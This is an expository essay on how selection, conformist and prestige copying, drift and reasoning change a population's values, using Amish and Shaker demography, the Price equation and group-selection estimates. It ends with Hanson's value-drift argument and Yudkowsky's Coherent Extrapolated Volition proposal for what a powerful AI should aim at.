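# Selection, Competition and Cultural Evolution as Causes of Endless Value Change

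## Values, selection and the idea of extrapolated reflection

People's values change over the centuries, partly because people learn facts, hear arguments, or notice that two of their commitments clash, and partly because people who hold some values have more children or win more wars than people who hold others. The economist Robin Hanson and several other writers argue that this kind of competition will determine most of the values of the long-term future, and that reasoning will have only a slight effect. Their argument bears on a proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. The proposal is that a very powerful AI should serve the values people would reach after long reflection.

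The Shakers are a celibate Christian sect, founded in England in 1747, who hold all their goods in common. They have no children, so they have always depended on converts to carry on their values. After coming to America they grew to about 5,000 believers in communities from Indiana to Maine, according to WBUR's *With new member in Maine, the number of Shakers in the U.S* (2025). Conversions later fell, and by 1900 there were 855 Shakers, according to the magazine Commonweal, which adds that few of the orphans and poor children whom the villages took in stayed on as adults. By August 2025 the last active community had two full members and one novice, along with more than a thousand friends who believe in Shaker values but cannot commit to the life.

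The Amish, a Christian group who travel by horse and buggy, recruit very few outsiders. Cory Anderson, who studies their demography at Penn State, found only 154 converts over the past 70 or 80 years. But the average Amish woman has 6.1 children, and about 85% of people born Amish remain. The population was several thousand in 1910. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that it had reached 421,200 by June 2026. The college puts the doubling time at about 20 years, though the latest annual increase of about 10,245 people implies one closer to 28.

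The contrast is imperfect, since Amish children join the church as young adults and someone has to persuade them to. Still, Amish values became more common without many outsiders changing their minds. Conquest can have the same effect as births. When one people defeats another and absorbs the survivors, the winners' norms spread whether or not anyone finds them convincing.

### Values, carriers and reflection

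Values are what an agent or a culture wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. For example, Amish families who start new settlements look for cheap farmland and rural isolation, but mostly because these support a way of life that they value for its own sake. What an agent or a culture chooses and what it endorses are both evidence of its values, and the two can conflict. A carrier is anything that holds values and can pass them on, including people, groups, institutions and AI systems.

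Reflection means changing one's values by learning facts, hearing arguments and making one's commitments consistent. Selection makes a value more common when its carriers survive, reproduce, gain resources or get copied more than others do.

Copying makes selection and reflection harder to distinguish. Someone who adopts a norm after weighing the case for it has reflected, while someone who adopts it because rich and admired neighbours live by it has contributed to selection, but may sincerely report having been convinced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) gives an example from science. One can describe the spread of a hypothesis as a struggle between competing ideas, or describe the same events as scientists choosing theories for their explanatory power and elegance. So a change can be both selection and reflection. The two can be distinguished where a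 value would have spread just as well with bad arguments behind it, or where it would have disappeared despite good ones.

A value is adaptive if it tends to make its carrier's lineage more numerous or more influential in the long run. Calling a value adaptive is not praise, since cruelty could be adaptive in some conditions and kindness in others. A value can also spread without being adaptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that because people learn from peers and authority figures as well as from parents, a trait can spread even while it lowers the fitness of the individuals who bear it. Shaker celibacy, for example, spread this way until about the time of the Civil War.

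### What selection needs

The usual statement of the conditions for selection comes from the biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thought it perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. It has three parts:

1. Individuals in a population differ in body or behaviour.
2. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
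3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

In 1985, Lewontin gave a simpler version of the inheritance condition, which requires that variation be partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes this version. When a population has variation, inheritance and differential success, we can expect its make-up to change.

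Lewontin noted that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genetic or cultural inheritance. Selection can therefore act on a value, such as the wish for a large family, even if genes have no influence on it. American households differ in how many children they want, and this difference is reflected in how many they have. Amish women have 6.1 children on average and 85% of those children stay Amish, so each generation is about 2.6 times the size of the one before (6.1 × 0.85 ÷ 2, ignoring early deaths). At the national average of 1.5 children that Anderson gives, a population with no immigration shrinks to three quarters of its size each generation.

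Natural selection also needs no struggle. Lewontin's example was a pair of bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share rises, though neither strain takes anything from the other. Selection can also act on units larger than individuals. Applied to populations, the same conditions describe how one population's share of the species grows at the expense of another's. Darwin had already extended the idea to language, where shorter and easier words spread, and he insisted that this was literally natural selection.

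Norms are good candidates for selection because people pass them on. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the modern study of cultural evolution, define culture as information that affects behaviour and that people acquire from one another through teaching, imitation and other social learning. People often copy norms inaccurately, but if they tend to do what most others do, a norm can stay common even when each learner gets it slightly wrong.

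Lewontin himself came to reject the analogy with culture. In 1999 he and Joseph Fracchia argued that culture has no real counterpart to reproduction or natural selection, and that treating it as if it did leaves out the power relations and particular histories that explain cultural change. Researchers in the field have answered by defending a weaker claim, that selection can act on ideas even if they replicate less faithfully than genes. It requires only variation, some inherited resemblance over time, and a tendency for certain variants to spread because they suit local conditions better. This seems enough to show that selection on norms is possible, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. If a norm's success depends on what people in a given time and place make of it, then calling the process "selection" may explain little without a history of how that success came about.

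### Extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to make reflection into a goal for a machine is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which discusses what a superintelligent AI should aim at, assuming engineers could set its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is to get box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

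Extrapolated volition applies the same step to cases where more than one fact is missing. It is what people would want under four idealising conditions. The first is that they knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. The second is that they thought faster, which Yudkowsky stretched to include thinking better. For example, a person planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a simpler way.

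In Yudkowsky's extrapolation, people would also be "more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but in fact Fred hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Modelled with less hatred, Fred is horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

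The remaining condition is that people "had grown up farther together". People form their values in company, and a model of each person deciding alone in a padded cell would miss the social forces that make them kinder. This condition brings something like selection into the procedure, because extrapolating people together means extrapolating how ideas spread among them, and ideas spread for many reasons besides merit. Yudkowsky allowed for this to some extent. The procedure might exclude some social dynamics as not worth extrapolating, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. More generally, what it includes would depend partly on people's own wishes about which of their desires should count.

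All this yields a volition for each person, and an AI that serves everyone needs more. Yudkowsky wanted it to act where extrapolated wishes agree, and to leave options open where humanity's future choices are hard to predict. Agreement was not to be a head count. A strong and settled wish among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference among 60%, and ruling out a disaster would take less consensus than steering towards one particular future. (Later in the same paper he moved these weighting rules out of the core proposal, for fear that they would make a bad starting design too hard to change.)

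Yudkowsky had reasons to expect a fair amount of agreement. Many quarrels rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would disown, and the idealising conditions should reduce all three. Hatreds also tend to cancel because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. These are plausibility arguments without data, and he did not treat them as conclusive. Humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should fail visibly and safely instead of guessing. People might also cohere around something ugly. If 80% of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, which he called "a real possibility" under the design.

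The obvious alternative is to write down some good principles and have the AI follow them. Yudkowsky objected partly because such a list leaves too much out. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and if programmers managed to transfer rough versions of ten, the AI would completely disregard the rest. It might, for example, keep everyone from harm at the cost of their liberty. A list also preserves the moral errors of the people who write it. Many people once considered slavery normal, and later generations may judge some ordinary practice of today just as badly. Someone who writes down four great principles has no remedy if one of them is wrong, whereas a procedure that models moral growth can, in principle, find the error.

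Another question is who writes the list. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to get it right. He asked what advice he would give them and what advice they would give him. Both sides might accept a general rule that programmers should not trust their present selves, but should extrapolate wiser ones and include the whole world in the extrapolation, even though neither side would accept the other's scripture or politics. He took this rule as the advice to follow. It also gives people less reason to fight over who programs the machine.

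Yudkowsky meant the procedure as an "initial dynamic", whose first task is to work out what people would want in its place. It could rewrite itself or disappear. He granted that different starting definitions might settle into different stable end points, but this did not much trouble him so long as the result was a good place to live. He also treated the details as provisional, and warned in the paper that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He kept the core of it in a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, where the task is to combine the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species, meaning states in which a person's principles and particular judgements no longer conflict.

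A related idea is the long reflection, a proposed period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before it does anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea, including those of the philosopher William MacAskill, who would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing and then keep as many options open as possible.

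### A forecast and a philosophical question

While a civilisation reflects for ten thousand years, some groups in it may have more children, grow richer or be copied more than others. The forecasting question is therefore whether selection or reasoning will decide what future people, cultures and machines value. Relevant evidence includes the record of what has changed values in the past, and whatever can be learned about how strong competition will be and whether anyone could restrain it. A forecast is not a recommendation, since someone may expect selection to win and be appalled by the prospect.

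Even if selection does win, extended reflection might still define a target worth aiming at. The diamond is in box B even if Fred never finds out, and similarly, what people would want after long thought does not seem to depend on whether they ever do the thinking. But if past selection gave Fred his wants, it is not obvious why extrapolating from this particular moment should have any special authority. And even if reasoning governs the future instead, careful people might reason their way to different conclusions, leaving an AI with no single target to aim at.

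## How selection, copying, chance and reasoning change a population's values

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that makes it possible to measure selection and reasoning in the same unit. It applies wherever members of one generation influence members of the next, whether they pass on genes, songs or norms. Apart from small differences of notation, *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* uses this form:

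Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- z is how strongly one person in the older generation holds some value, say on a scale from 0 to 10. A bar means an average, so z̄ is the average strength of the value and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- w is a person's fitness, meaning the number of people in the next generation who take the value from them. In cultural cases this can include pupils and imitators as well as children. The average fitness is w̄.
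- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and value. It is positive if people who hold the value strongly tend to leave more successors, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency.
- Δz is the difference between a person's successors and that person.
- E(wΔz) is the average of w times Δz over the older generation, so that a shift among one person's successors counts in proportion to how many there are.

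In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) calls the part with the covariance the selection term and the other part the transmission term.

Suppose a village's older generation is Ana, Ben, Carla and Dov, and z is how much each values hospitality to strangers. Feeding guests is expensive, so the more hospitable villagers raise fewer children, and each child learns from the villager who raised them. The children then hear a good case for hospitality, which raises each child's z by one point.

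| Villager | z | w | Δz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| Carla | 6 | 2 | +1 |
| Dov | 8 | 1 | +1 |

The average z is 5 and the average w is 2. The covariance is the average of w times z minus the product of the two averages, or (6 + 8 + 12 + 8)/4 − 2 × 5 = −1.5. Dividing by w̄ gives a selection term of −0.75. Every Δz is 1, so E(wΔz) is 2 and the transmission term is +1. The average therefore rises by 0.25, to 5.25. Averaging the eight children directly (3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7, 9) gives the same result. If the arguments had moved each child by only half a point, the average would have fallen to 4.75, even though every child would still have been more hospitable than the person who raised them.

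The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict anything. One can calculate its terms only after the new generation has formed its values, and they may differ in the next generation. The split between the terms also depends on who counts as whose predecessor. Suppose one of Ana's children gives up Ana's view after listening to Dov. This conversion belongs in the transmission term if one traces descent through upbringing, but it raises the selection term if one traces descent through influence, because Dov has then gained a successor. To compare reasoning with selection, one has to choose a rule and keep to it. Tracing descent through upbringing is the natural rule for asking whether births and conquest outpace argument.

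### Selection and transmission in opposite directions

Nettle simulated 20 generations of 1,000 singers, each of whom learned from five members of the generation before. Here z was the complexity of a person's songs, measured by how unpredictable they were. In the first run, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot some details and filled in something more obvious. The two terms conflicted in the third run. Virtuosos with complicated songs attracted the most learners, but the learners simplified what they heard by more than enough to offset this. Songs became simpler in all three runs. The graphs of average complexity looked almost identical, although selection favoured simple songs in the first run, neither kind in the second and complex songs in the third.

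A steady trend in a society's values is weak evidence of selection. Biologists can usually infer selection from a trend because genes are copied faithfully and mutations are random with respect to what is useful, so copying itself causes almost no directional change. But people alter what they learn, often in consistent directions, which can produce a trend without selection. In experiments where each participant retells a story to the next, selection is impossible because everyone has exactly one successor. Yet within a few retellings the story often bears little relation to the original. Nettle suspects that such changes explain much of what looks designed in human culture.

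This offers some hope that reasoning matters, but less than it may seem, because the transmission term includes forgetting, wishful thinking and inattention as well as reflection, and these can cancel or outweigh one another. It also includes dispositions that past genetic selection built into people. If humans find some norms easier to accept because similar behaviour helped their ancestors reproduce, each generation will drift back towards those norms, and the change may feel to them like reaching a more reasonable view.

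### How people come by their values

Boyd and Richerson have built mathematical models of the main ways culture passes between people. The simplest is from parents to children. Where children learn mainly at home, a value spreads or declines with the birth rate of the people who hold it. Amish values have spread this way. But people also learn selectively from peers, teachers and strangers.

Conformist copying means adopting the more common view more often than its share of the population would suggest. Suppose each learner looks at three adults chosen at random and adopts whatever most of them believe. A value held by 60% of adults will then spread to about 65% of the next generation, and one held by 40% will fall to about 35%. Any majority grows, whatever the merits of its view. In *The Evolution of Human Ultra-sociality*, Richerson and Boyd (1997) argue that this habit might be useful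 where migrants keep bringing in ideas suited to other places, because a practice's local popularity is a sign that it works there. They acknowledge that researchers knew too little about how much people actually use the rule.

Prestige copying means choosing whom to learn from by their success, charm or power. Young people who pick a role model for one reason may also adopt that person's other norms and attitudes without examining them, so a value can spread because it happens to be common among admired people, even if it did not contribute to their success. Prestige copying can even reduce reproduction. If a career that wins admiration leaves little time for children, people who copy those who succeed in it will also copy their small families. Nettle mentions this as a possible explanation for the historical fall in family size.

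Of the ways a population's values change, guided variation comes closest to reflection. People acquire a norm and then alter it, through trial and error or by thinking about it, and the next generation starts from the altered version, so small corrections can add up over time. Guided variation can also change a population in which everyone agrees, which selection can't. If all the villagers had the same z, the covariance would be zero however many children each of them had, but an argument could still change everyone's z. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, count guided innovation among the basic forces of cultural change, alongside biased copying and natural selection.

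A value can also become more or less common through chance in who is copied, which is called random drift. If half of the adults hold some value and each of N learners copies one adult at random, the share among the learners will typically differ from 50% by about √(0.25/N). That is 5 percentage points in a band of 100 people and 0.05 points in a population of a million. By comparison, a 5% disadvantage in leaving successors lowers the value's share by about 1.25 points in a generation. In the small band, drift therefore has the larger effect at first. But the disadvantage lowers the share every generation, while drift sometimes raises it and sometimes lowers it, so their cumulative effects are similar after about 16 generations, and selection usually dominates from then on.

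The Price equation has no separate term for chance. A lucky run of pupils produces a covariance, just as a real advantage does, and we can tell them apart by checking whether the covariance persists over generations. Chance can also remove whole groups. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity*, a study of the Paleolithic, modeled traits that didn't affect survival. The model indicates that frequent extinction of small local groups could reduce cultural diversity and slow cumulative change about as much as conformist copying does. So when a norm disappears along with the people who held it, we can't conclude from this alone that the norm caused their extinction.

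### Why harmful norms spread

People often do better by copying a practice even when they don't understand why it works. *How should people approach traditions?*, from the University of Notre Dame, describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known example, bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root, boil the liquid, and let the rest sit for two more days before baking it. The work takes about a quarter of their day, and they can't say why it's needed. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents acute illness, so a woman who tried the shorter method would notice nothing wrong, but her family would develop chronic cyanide poisoning years later.

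But a pointless or damaging tradition may look the same to her. Boyd and Richerson's *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* argues that people cannot have cumulative culture without being credulous towards some harmful beliefs. A young Aleut hunter, for example, can try one or two changes to the design of a kayak, but so few trials can't show him whether his father's design is the best available, so he has to accept most of it on trust. Natural selection cannot equip people to copy only good practices, because they would need to recognise the good ones, and they copy others because they lack that knowledge.

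Moral norms seem especially exposed to this. People can discover in an afternoon that a kayak leaks, but nobody can run a trial of several marriage systems and compare the results over generations. Boyd and Richerson note that practices which are hard to try out or observe, such as family organisation, tend to be conservative. Experiments also suggest that people copy more than they need to. After being shown how to open a puzzle box, children and adults repeat steps that do nothing, even when they are alone or have been told to leave those steps out. They do this more when the demonstrator is older and more prestigious.

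Two further mechanisms let a norm spread or persist while it harms those who hold it. One is recruitment from outside the family, as with Shaker celibacy. The other is enforcement, where people punish both those who violate a norm and those who fail to punish violators. Richerson and Boyd point out that such enforcement can stabilise any arbitrary behaviour, even wearing neckties to work. Once enforcement is established, each person does best to comply, whatever they privately think of the norm.

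Henrich's defence of tradition is strongest for practices that have faced repeated tests of health and survival. But passing those tests doesn't make a tradition moral or true, as the University of Notre Dame essay argues.

### Arguments against a steady disadvantage

A hypothetical model illustrates how persuasion and selection might balance. People tend to accept a certain value when they think carefully, but holding it uses resources, such as time or money, that they would otherwise have spent on raising children. A share p of the population holds the value. In each generation, holders leave a fraction s fewer successors than other people, and arguments then convert a share m of those who don't hold it.

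In the Price equation, with z equal to 1 for holders and 0 for everyone else, the selection term is −sp(1−p) and the transmission term is m(1−p), each divided by the average fitness. For small s that average is close to 1, so the change in p per generation is about

(1−p)(m − sp).

The losses grow as the value becomes more common, because more people have the disadvantage it brings, while the conversion rate stays at m. The two balance when sp equals m, so p settles at m/s. If m is at least as large as s, conversions outpace losses until everyone holds the value. With m = 1% and s = 5%, p settles at 20%. If arguments converted 3% per generation, it would settle at 60%.

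The population approaches this balance slowly. If 90% of people hold the value at the start, selection takes about 60 generations, or roughly 1,500 years, to reduce that share to 50%. People living during the decline might see that a large majority held the well-argued view and conclude that reasoning had prevailed.

Amish women have 6.1 children on average, against 1.5 for women nationally, which puts other Americans at a reproductive disadvantage of about 75%. About 15% of people born Amish leave. If we treat leaving as conversion, the non-Amish share of the population would settle at roughly 0.15/0.75, or 20% again. This isn't a reliable forecast, because neither rate is likely to last for centuries and people leave the Amish for many reasons besides arguments. But it illustrates how a group's share of the population can decline for a long time despite a high rate of conversion to that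 group.

The result depends heavily on some convenient assumptions, including that arguments convert the same share of people however few already hold the value. This could happen if each generation could rediscover the case for it in a library. If people are instead converted only by meeting holders, the conversion rate becomes m times p, and the change in p is about p(1−p)(m − s). The value then takes over if m exceeds s and dies out if s exceeds m, so there is no stable minority.

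Conformity can hinder a new value more than a disadvantage does. Suppose learners follow the majority of three random adults, as above, and arguments then convert 1% of the rest each generation. Even without any disadvantage, a value that starts from nothing stays at about 1%, because conformist copying undoes nearly all of each generation's conversions. If half the population holds the value at the start, it eventually spreads to everyone. In such a population, the effect of arguments depends less on their quality than on whether something else has already made their conclusion common.

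The model also assumes that people are only persuaded to adopt the value, never to abandon it. If temptation or bad arguments draw away 1% of holders in each generation, the resting point in the original example falls from 20% to about 16%. And s is unlikely to stay fixed, since people who adopt a value may pass laws or found institutions that reduce the disadvantage of holding it. A successful argument for parental leave, for example, might change which families can afford children.

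Nettle objects more basically that models of this kind treat influence as passing once from a predecessor to a successor. Two people who argue for a month may each end up with a view that neither held before, which makes it unclear who influenced whom. Nettle's example is a populist policy that appeals on first hearing but proves unconvincing under sustained discussion. Whether it spreads depends on how many reasoned conversations people have for each sound bite. So m depends partly on how a society conducts its discussions, and the same argument could have a much lower m in one century than in the one before.

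### Selection between groups

Groups compete as well as individuals, and a norm that puts individuals at a disadvantage can still spread if groups that have it outlast or absorb groups that don't. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) describes the usual account, in which conformity, prestige copying or punishment makes the members of each group alike and keeps the groups different from one another. Groups with more cooperative norms then outcompete the rest.

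Selection between groups can work for culture where it would fail for genes. Migration reduces the genetic differences between groups, but cultural differences can persist if newcomers adopt local norms. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, for example, the Nuer of southern Sudan expanded at the expense of the Dinka, who also kept cattle there. Richerson and colleagues cite research that traces the Nuer's larger tribal organisation to their customs about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's. Larger tribes could send more fighters into disputes. Many defeated Dinka survived and joined Nuer tribes, so the Nuer way of life spread further than Nuer ancestry did.

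The best-known estimate of the speed of this process comes from *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995), which used anthropologists' accounts of warfare in New Guinea before colonial contact. When a clan lost badly, its members usually fled to friends and relatives elsewhere, so the clan ceased to exist although most of its people lived. In the five populations with usable figures, between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared each generation. Richerson and Boyd, summarising the work, put the long-term rate for the area at probably 10% to 20%. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* gives only the lower figure, 10% every 25 years. New groups formed when large, successful ones split, so a new group inherited its parent's norms.

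They calculated that at these rates, a favoured institution that starts out rare could become common in about a thousand years. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose 10% of groups without the institution die out each generation, no groups with it do, and surviving groups of both kinds split to replace the lost ones in proportion to their numbers. The institution then goes from 1% of groups to half in about 44 generations, or 1,100 years. If the institution gives only partial protection, so that 12% of groups with it die out each generation compared with 15% of groups without it, the same rise takes about 3,300 years.

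The estimate is therefore of what selection between groups could achieve, and nobody observed an institution spreading this way in the New Guinea highlands. Richerson and Boyd acknowledge that there is little evidence from the region that cultural differences lasted long or determined which groups disappeared. Turchin notes in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that 18% of Mae Enga clans disappeared per generation, but clans fought mostly within their own language group. Clans that fought each other therefore had nearly the same norms, and their frequent defeats did little to change those norms. The island has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole cultures there rarely eliminated one another.

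Even at the faster estimated rate, selection is too slow to explain changes in attitudes within one lifetime, and it may leave harmful norms uncorrected for centuries. Hanson's argument about modern culture depends on this possibility. Groups can change much faster by copying their neighbours. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts two kinds of innovation among groups of lobster fishers. Radios can spread by copying because other fishers can see the antennas on a boat. Good bookkeeping is invisible from outside, so it might spread only because groups without it fail. Moral norms could spread in either way, depending on whether outsiders can see them and recognise what they do for the group.

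Researchers also disagree about how blind cultural selection is. Drawing on the philosopher Kim Sterelny's criticism, *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* points out that people usually learn from many others and from their surroundings, which dilutes any one person's influence. If learners average the views of five people chosen at random, the variance between individuals falls to about a fifth in one generation, leaving selection less to act on. Smith accepts that cultural groups compete, but doubts that people adopt their group's norms as unquestioningly as they do in the standard models. People seem to evaluate norms and reshape them where they can, often out of self-interest. Because individuals do well when their group does, the result is often good for the group too. On that view, some of what looks like selection between groups is people choosing their institutions with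 competition in mind.

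## Hanson's case that values will keep changing without being chosen

Hanson made this case mainly in two blog posts. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009) he tried to explain why present values are so unusual and what will replace them. In *On Value Drift* (2018) he asked how far values may move and whether anyone can stop them. Combined, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human values have changed greatly over history.
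2. People deliberately chose very little of that change.
3. Human culture is flexible enough to produce values much further from ours.
4. Nothing stops the process by default.
5. So values in the distant future will probably be far from ours.

### The dream time

"Dreamtime" is an English name for the era of creation in Aboriginal Australian belief, which establishes a society's values and laws. In 2009 Hanson applied the word to the present, a time when he thought people could act on false beliefs and non-adaptive values without suffering much for it. He argued that foragers also had many misconceptions, but that these rarely made them much worse off because their behaviour was adapted to their environment. Modern people are wealthy enough to make serious mistakes and still live long, happy lives.

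Hanson gave several other reasons why the present is so prone to delusion. He thinks people do many things to signal their qualities while believing they have other motives. For example, they pay for a relative's doctors to show that they care, but think they are doing it to make the relative well. People also evolved to devote more to charity, morals and leisure in good times, when building alliances and a reputation was worthwhile, and the whole modern era is a good time by ancestral standards. Professional storytellers now shape ideals far more skilfully than ancestral storytellers could, and they tell audiences or patrons what they want to hear. These are conjectures about human evolution, and Hanson offered no data for them in the post. His main example of non-adaptive behaviour, that people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could afford to raise, is better documented.

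This example also shows that selection has not stopped. Some people still leave far more successors than others, as the Amish do compared with other Americans. Wealth keeps people with small families alive and comfortable, but their share of the population still falls. Hanson's forecast relies on such differences, since he named Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons as groups that grow much faster than the people around them. The dream time is better understood as a period in which norms have changed faster than selection could respond.

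### The arithmetic of growth

Hanson expected the cushion to disappear because income cannot outgrow population for long. He calculated that even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, which seems impossible with the 10^70 atoms in our galaxy.

The calculation is right. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so one doubling per century would multiply income by 2^10,000, or about 10^3010. Hanson's atom count is, if anything, too high. The Sun contains about 10^57 atoms and the galaxy's stars have the mass of very roughly 10^11 Suns, which gives 10^68 atoms. Even with Hanson's figure of 10^70, each atom would eventually have to yield about 10^2940 times today's total income. The argument also holds over a much shorter period, because at the same rate income would grow by a factor of about 10^70 in only 23,000 years.

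Atoms do not strictly limit income, since a better song or medicine may use no more matter than a worse one. Hanson therefore also needs his claim, in the same post, that discovery will run into diminishing returns. With numbers this large, it's hard to believe that cleverer arrangements of matter could make up the difference, so it seems safe to conclude that growth must slow enormously.

But slower growth doesn't make anyone poor. If population stopped growing at the same time, everyone could stay rich. Hanson's prediction that most of our descendants will live near subsistence depends on some groups continuing to grow. If the 421,200 Amish kept doubling every 28 years, they would number 10 billion in about 400 years, and in about 6,000 years they would outnumber the atoms in the galaxy. Such growth has to end too. If everyone is free to have as many children as they like, and some lineages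 keep wanting large families, it will end when resources run short. A family whose values use a few per cent of its resources will then have fewer surviving children, and selection will act on such values as strongly as it did among foragers.

Hanson wrote that this will happen "unless strong central controls prevent it". A commenter on the post thought such controls were likely, because whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction wherever it starts to cause them problems. Fast-growing groups might also stop wanting large families, or more of their children might leave, long before the groups dominate.

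In 2009, Hanson expected value change to slow down. He wrote of "slow stable adaptive eons" to come, in which behaviour would again fit reality, and he expected people living near subsistence to be basically happy. He also thought a few choices made during the dream time, such as those about nuclear weapons or rampaging robots, might permanently change our descendants' options.

### Value drift in 2018

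Nine years later Hanson made a more general argument about value drift that did not depend on subsistence. He started from the idea that what happens in any region of space and time depends on what the actors there want, how much power each of them has, and what the universe allows. Someone who cares about the future can therefore lose out if people come to want different things, or if power passes to people who already do.

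Hanson listed seven influences on this process. Values tied to entrenched systems change less, which he called inertia. Civilisation's total influence grows over time. Values that consistently win important contests become more common. Power also shifts between agents at random. The values of individuals change in complex ways, and so do the values of whole groups together. Finally, most of these processes depend on background conditions such as technology and wealth. (Hanson's "culture drift" in this list covers any complex change that people's values undergo together. His later term "cultural drift" is narrower, and refers to norms moving away from adaptive ones.)

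He also expected drift to speed up, because he assumed that many of these processes run at roughly the pace of social change in general. In a later conversation he said that the economy now doubles about every 15 years, compared with every 1,000 years a few centuries ago and every quarter of a million years before farming. If values changed by a fixed amount per doubling, a century at today's rate would bring as much change as about 6,700 years did when the economy doubled every 1,000 years. Hanson thought another large jump in growth rates might come within a few centuries. People may also live longer, and so see more of the change themselves. But he gave no measurements to show that values keep pace with the economy, and it's not obvious how anyone would make them.

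Both posts can be right if drift speeds up while growth lasts and slows after it ends. But then the 2018 claim that drift has no obvious limit would hold only until growth ends.

### Random walks and selection

Hanson wrote that the historical trend "looks like a random walk", so "we see no obvious limit to how far values can drift". In a random walk, each step goes in a random direction regardless of the steps before it. If a coin toss moved the strength of some value up or down by one unit every century, many of the steps would cancel, but after n centuries the strength would typically be about √n units from where it began. It would be about 10 units away after 100 centuries and 100 after 10,000.

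Values can vary in many respects at once, so they are less likely to return to where they started. The mathematician George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk on a grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually in one or two dimensions. In three dimensions the chance is about 34%, and it falls as dimensions are added. If values did move at random, a society could go a very long time without returning to anything like its old morality.

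Unlike random drift, selection pushes values in a consistent direction for as long as the same kinds of carrier keep winning, so it eventually moves them further than chance does. If selection dominates, societies living in similar conditions should develop similar values, whereas random change should make them drift apart. One could also predict the direction of change by finding out which groups flourish, which wouldn't help if values moved at random. Selection can stop once all the surviving carriers hold the winning value, a possibility Hanson considers in his later writing on evolved values, whereas a pure random walk never settles.

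Hanson's list included competition and random shifts in influence as separate processes. By 2023 he put much more weight on competition. He told Katja Grace, an AI researcher, that values have changed mainly because some cultures succeeded in persisting, growing and being copied by others. His most confident prediction was that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with a random walk in values unless circumstances change unpredictably. In that case, values could track circumstances through selection and still look random to a historian, and the extent of value change would depend on how much circumstances changed.

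Even if the past looks like a random walk, this is poor evidence that drift has no limit. If human nature also pulled the value in the coin-toss process 2% of the way back towards its starting point each century, the typical distance from that point after 10 centuries would be 2.9 units, compared with 3.2 without the pull. Nobody could tell the two processes apart from a thousand years of one society's history, even with perfect records. Yet the typical distance would never rise above about 5 units with the pull, while without it the distance would grow without limit.

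### How much values have changed

Grace doubted that values had changed so much. She posted the conversation as *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, and the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased it in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. In Lantz's version, Hanson said that values had changed on almost any topic, including gender, family, work and religion. Grace suggested that these were mostly instrumental values, held as a means to something else, and that core values such as the wish to experience happiness had changed little. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do.

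Hanson had granted part of Grace's point elsewhere. The seminar notes in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* record him contrasting needs that have stayed the same, such as food, sleep and shelter, with laws and mission statements, which have clearly changed. But laws and mission statements can change because circumstances did. A society that repeals a law against lending at interest may have learned something about credit and still want what it wanted before.

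Grace then tried to describe what she would want to preserve. She enjoys broccoli, but would not mind if her tastes changed, so long as she still had food she liked. Hanson replied by describing increasingly abstract values. Someone might accept the loss of a favourite song if people still liked hip hop, or the loss of hip hop if they still liked music. They might even accept the loss of music if people still enjoyed something complex and difficult that allowed for skill and expression. He saw no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value.

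The ladder of levels at which values can be described is a problem for Hanson's argument as well as for Grace's. Values have changed almost completely at the level of particular songs and gods, but may hardly have changed since the Stone Age at the level of enjoying something skilful or belonging to a group. Without a principle for choosing the level, the claim that past values changed greatly is neither definitely true nor definitely false, and the same applies to the forecast that future values will be far from ours. Both would become definite if someone specified which losses they would mind.

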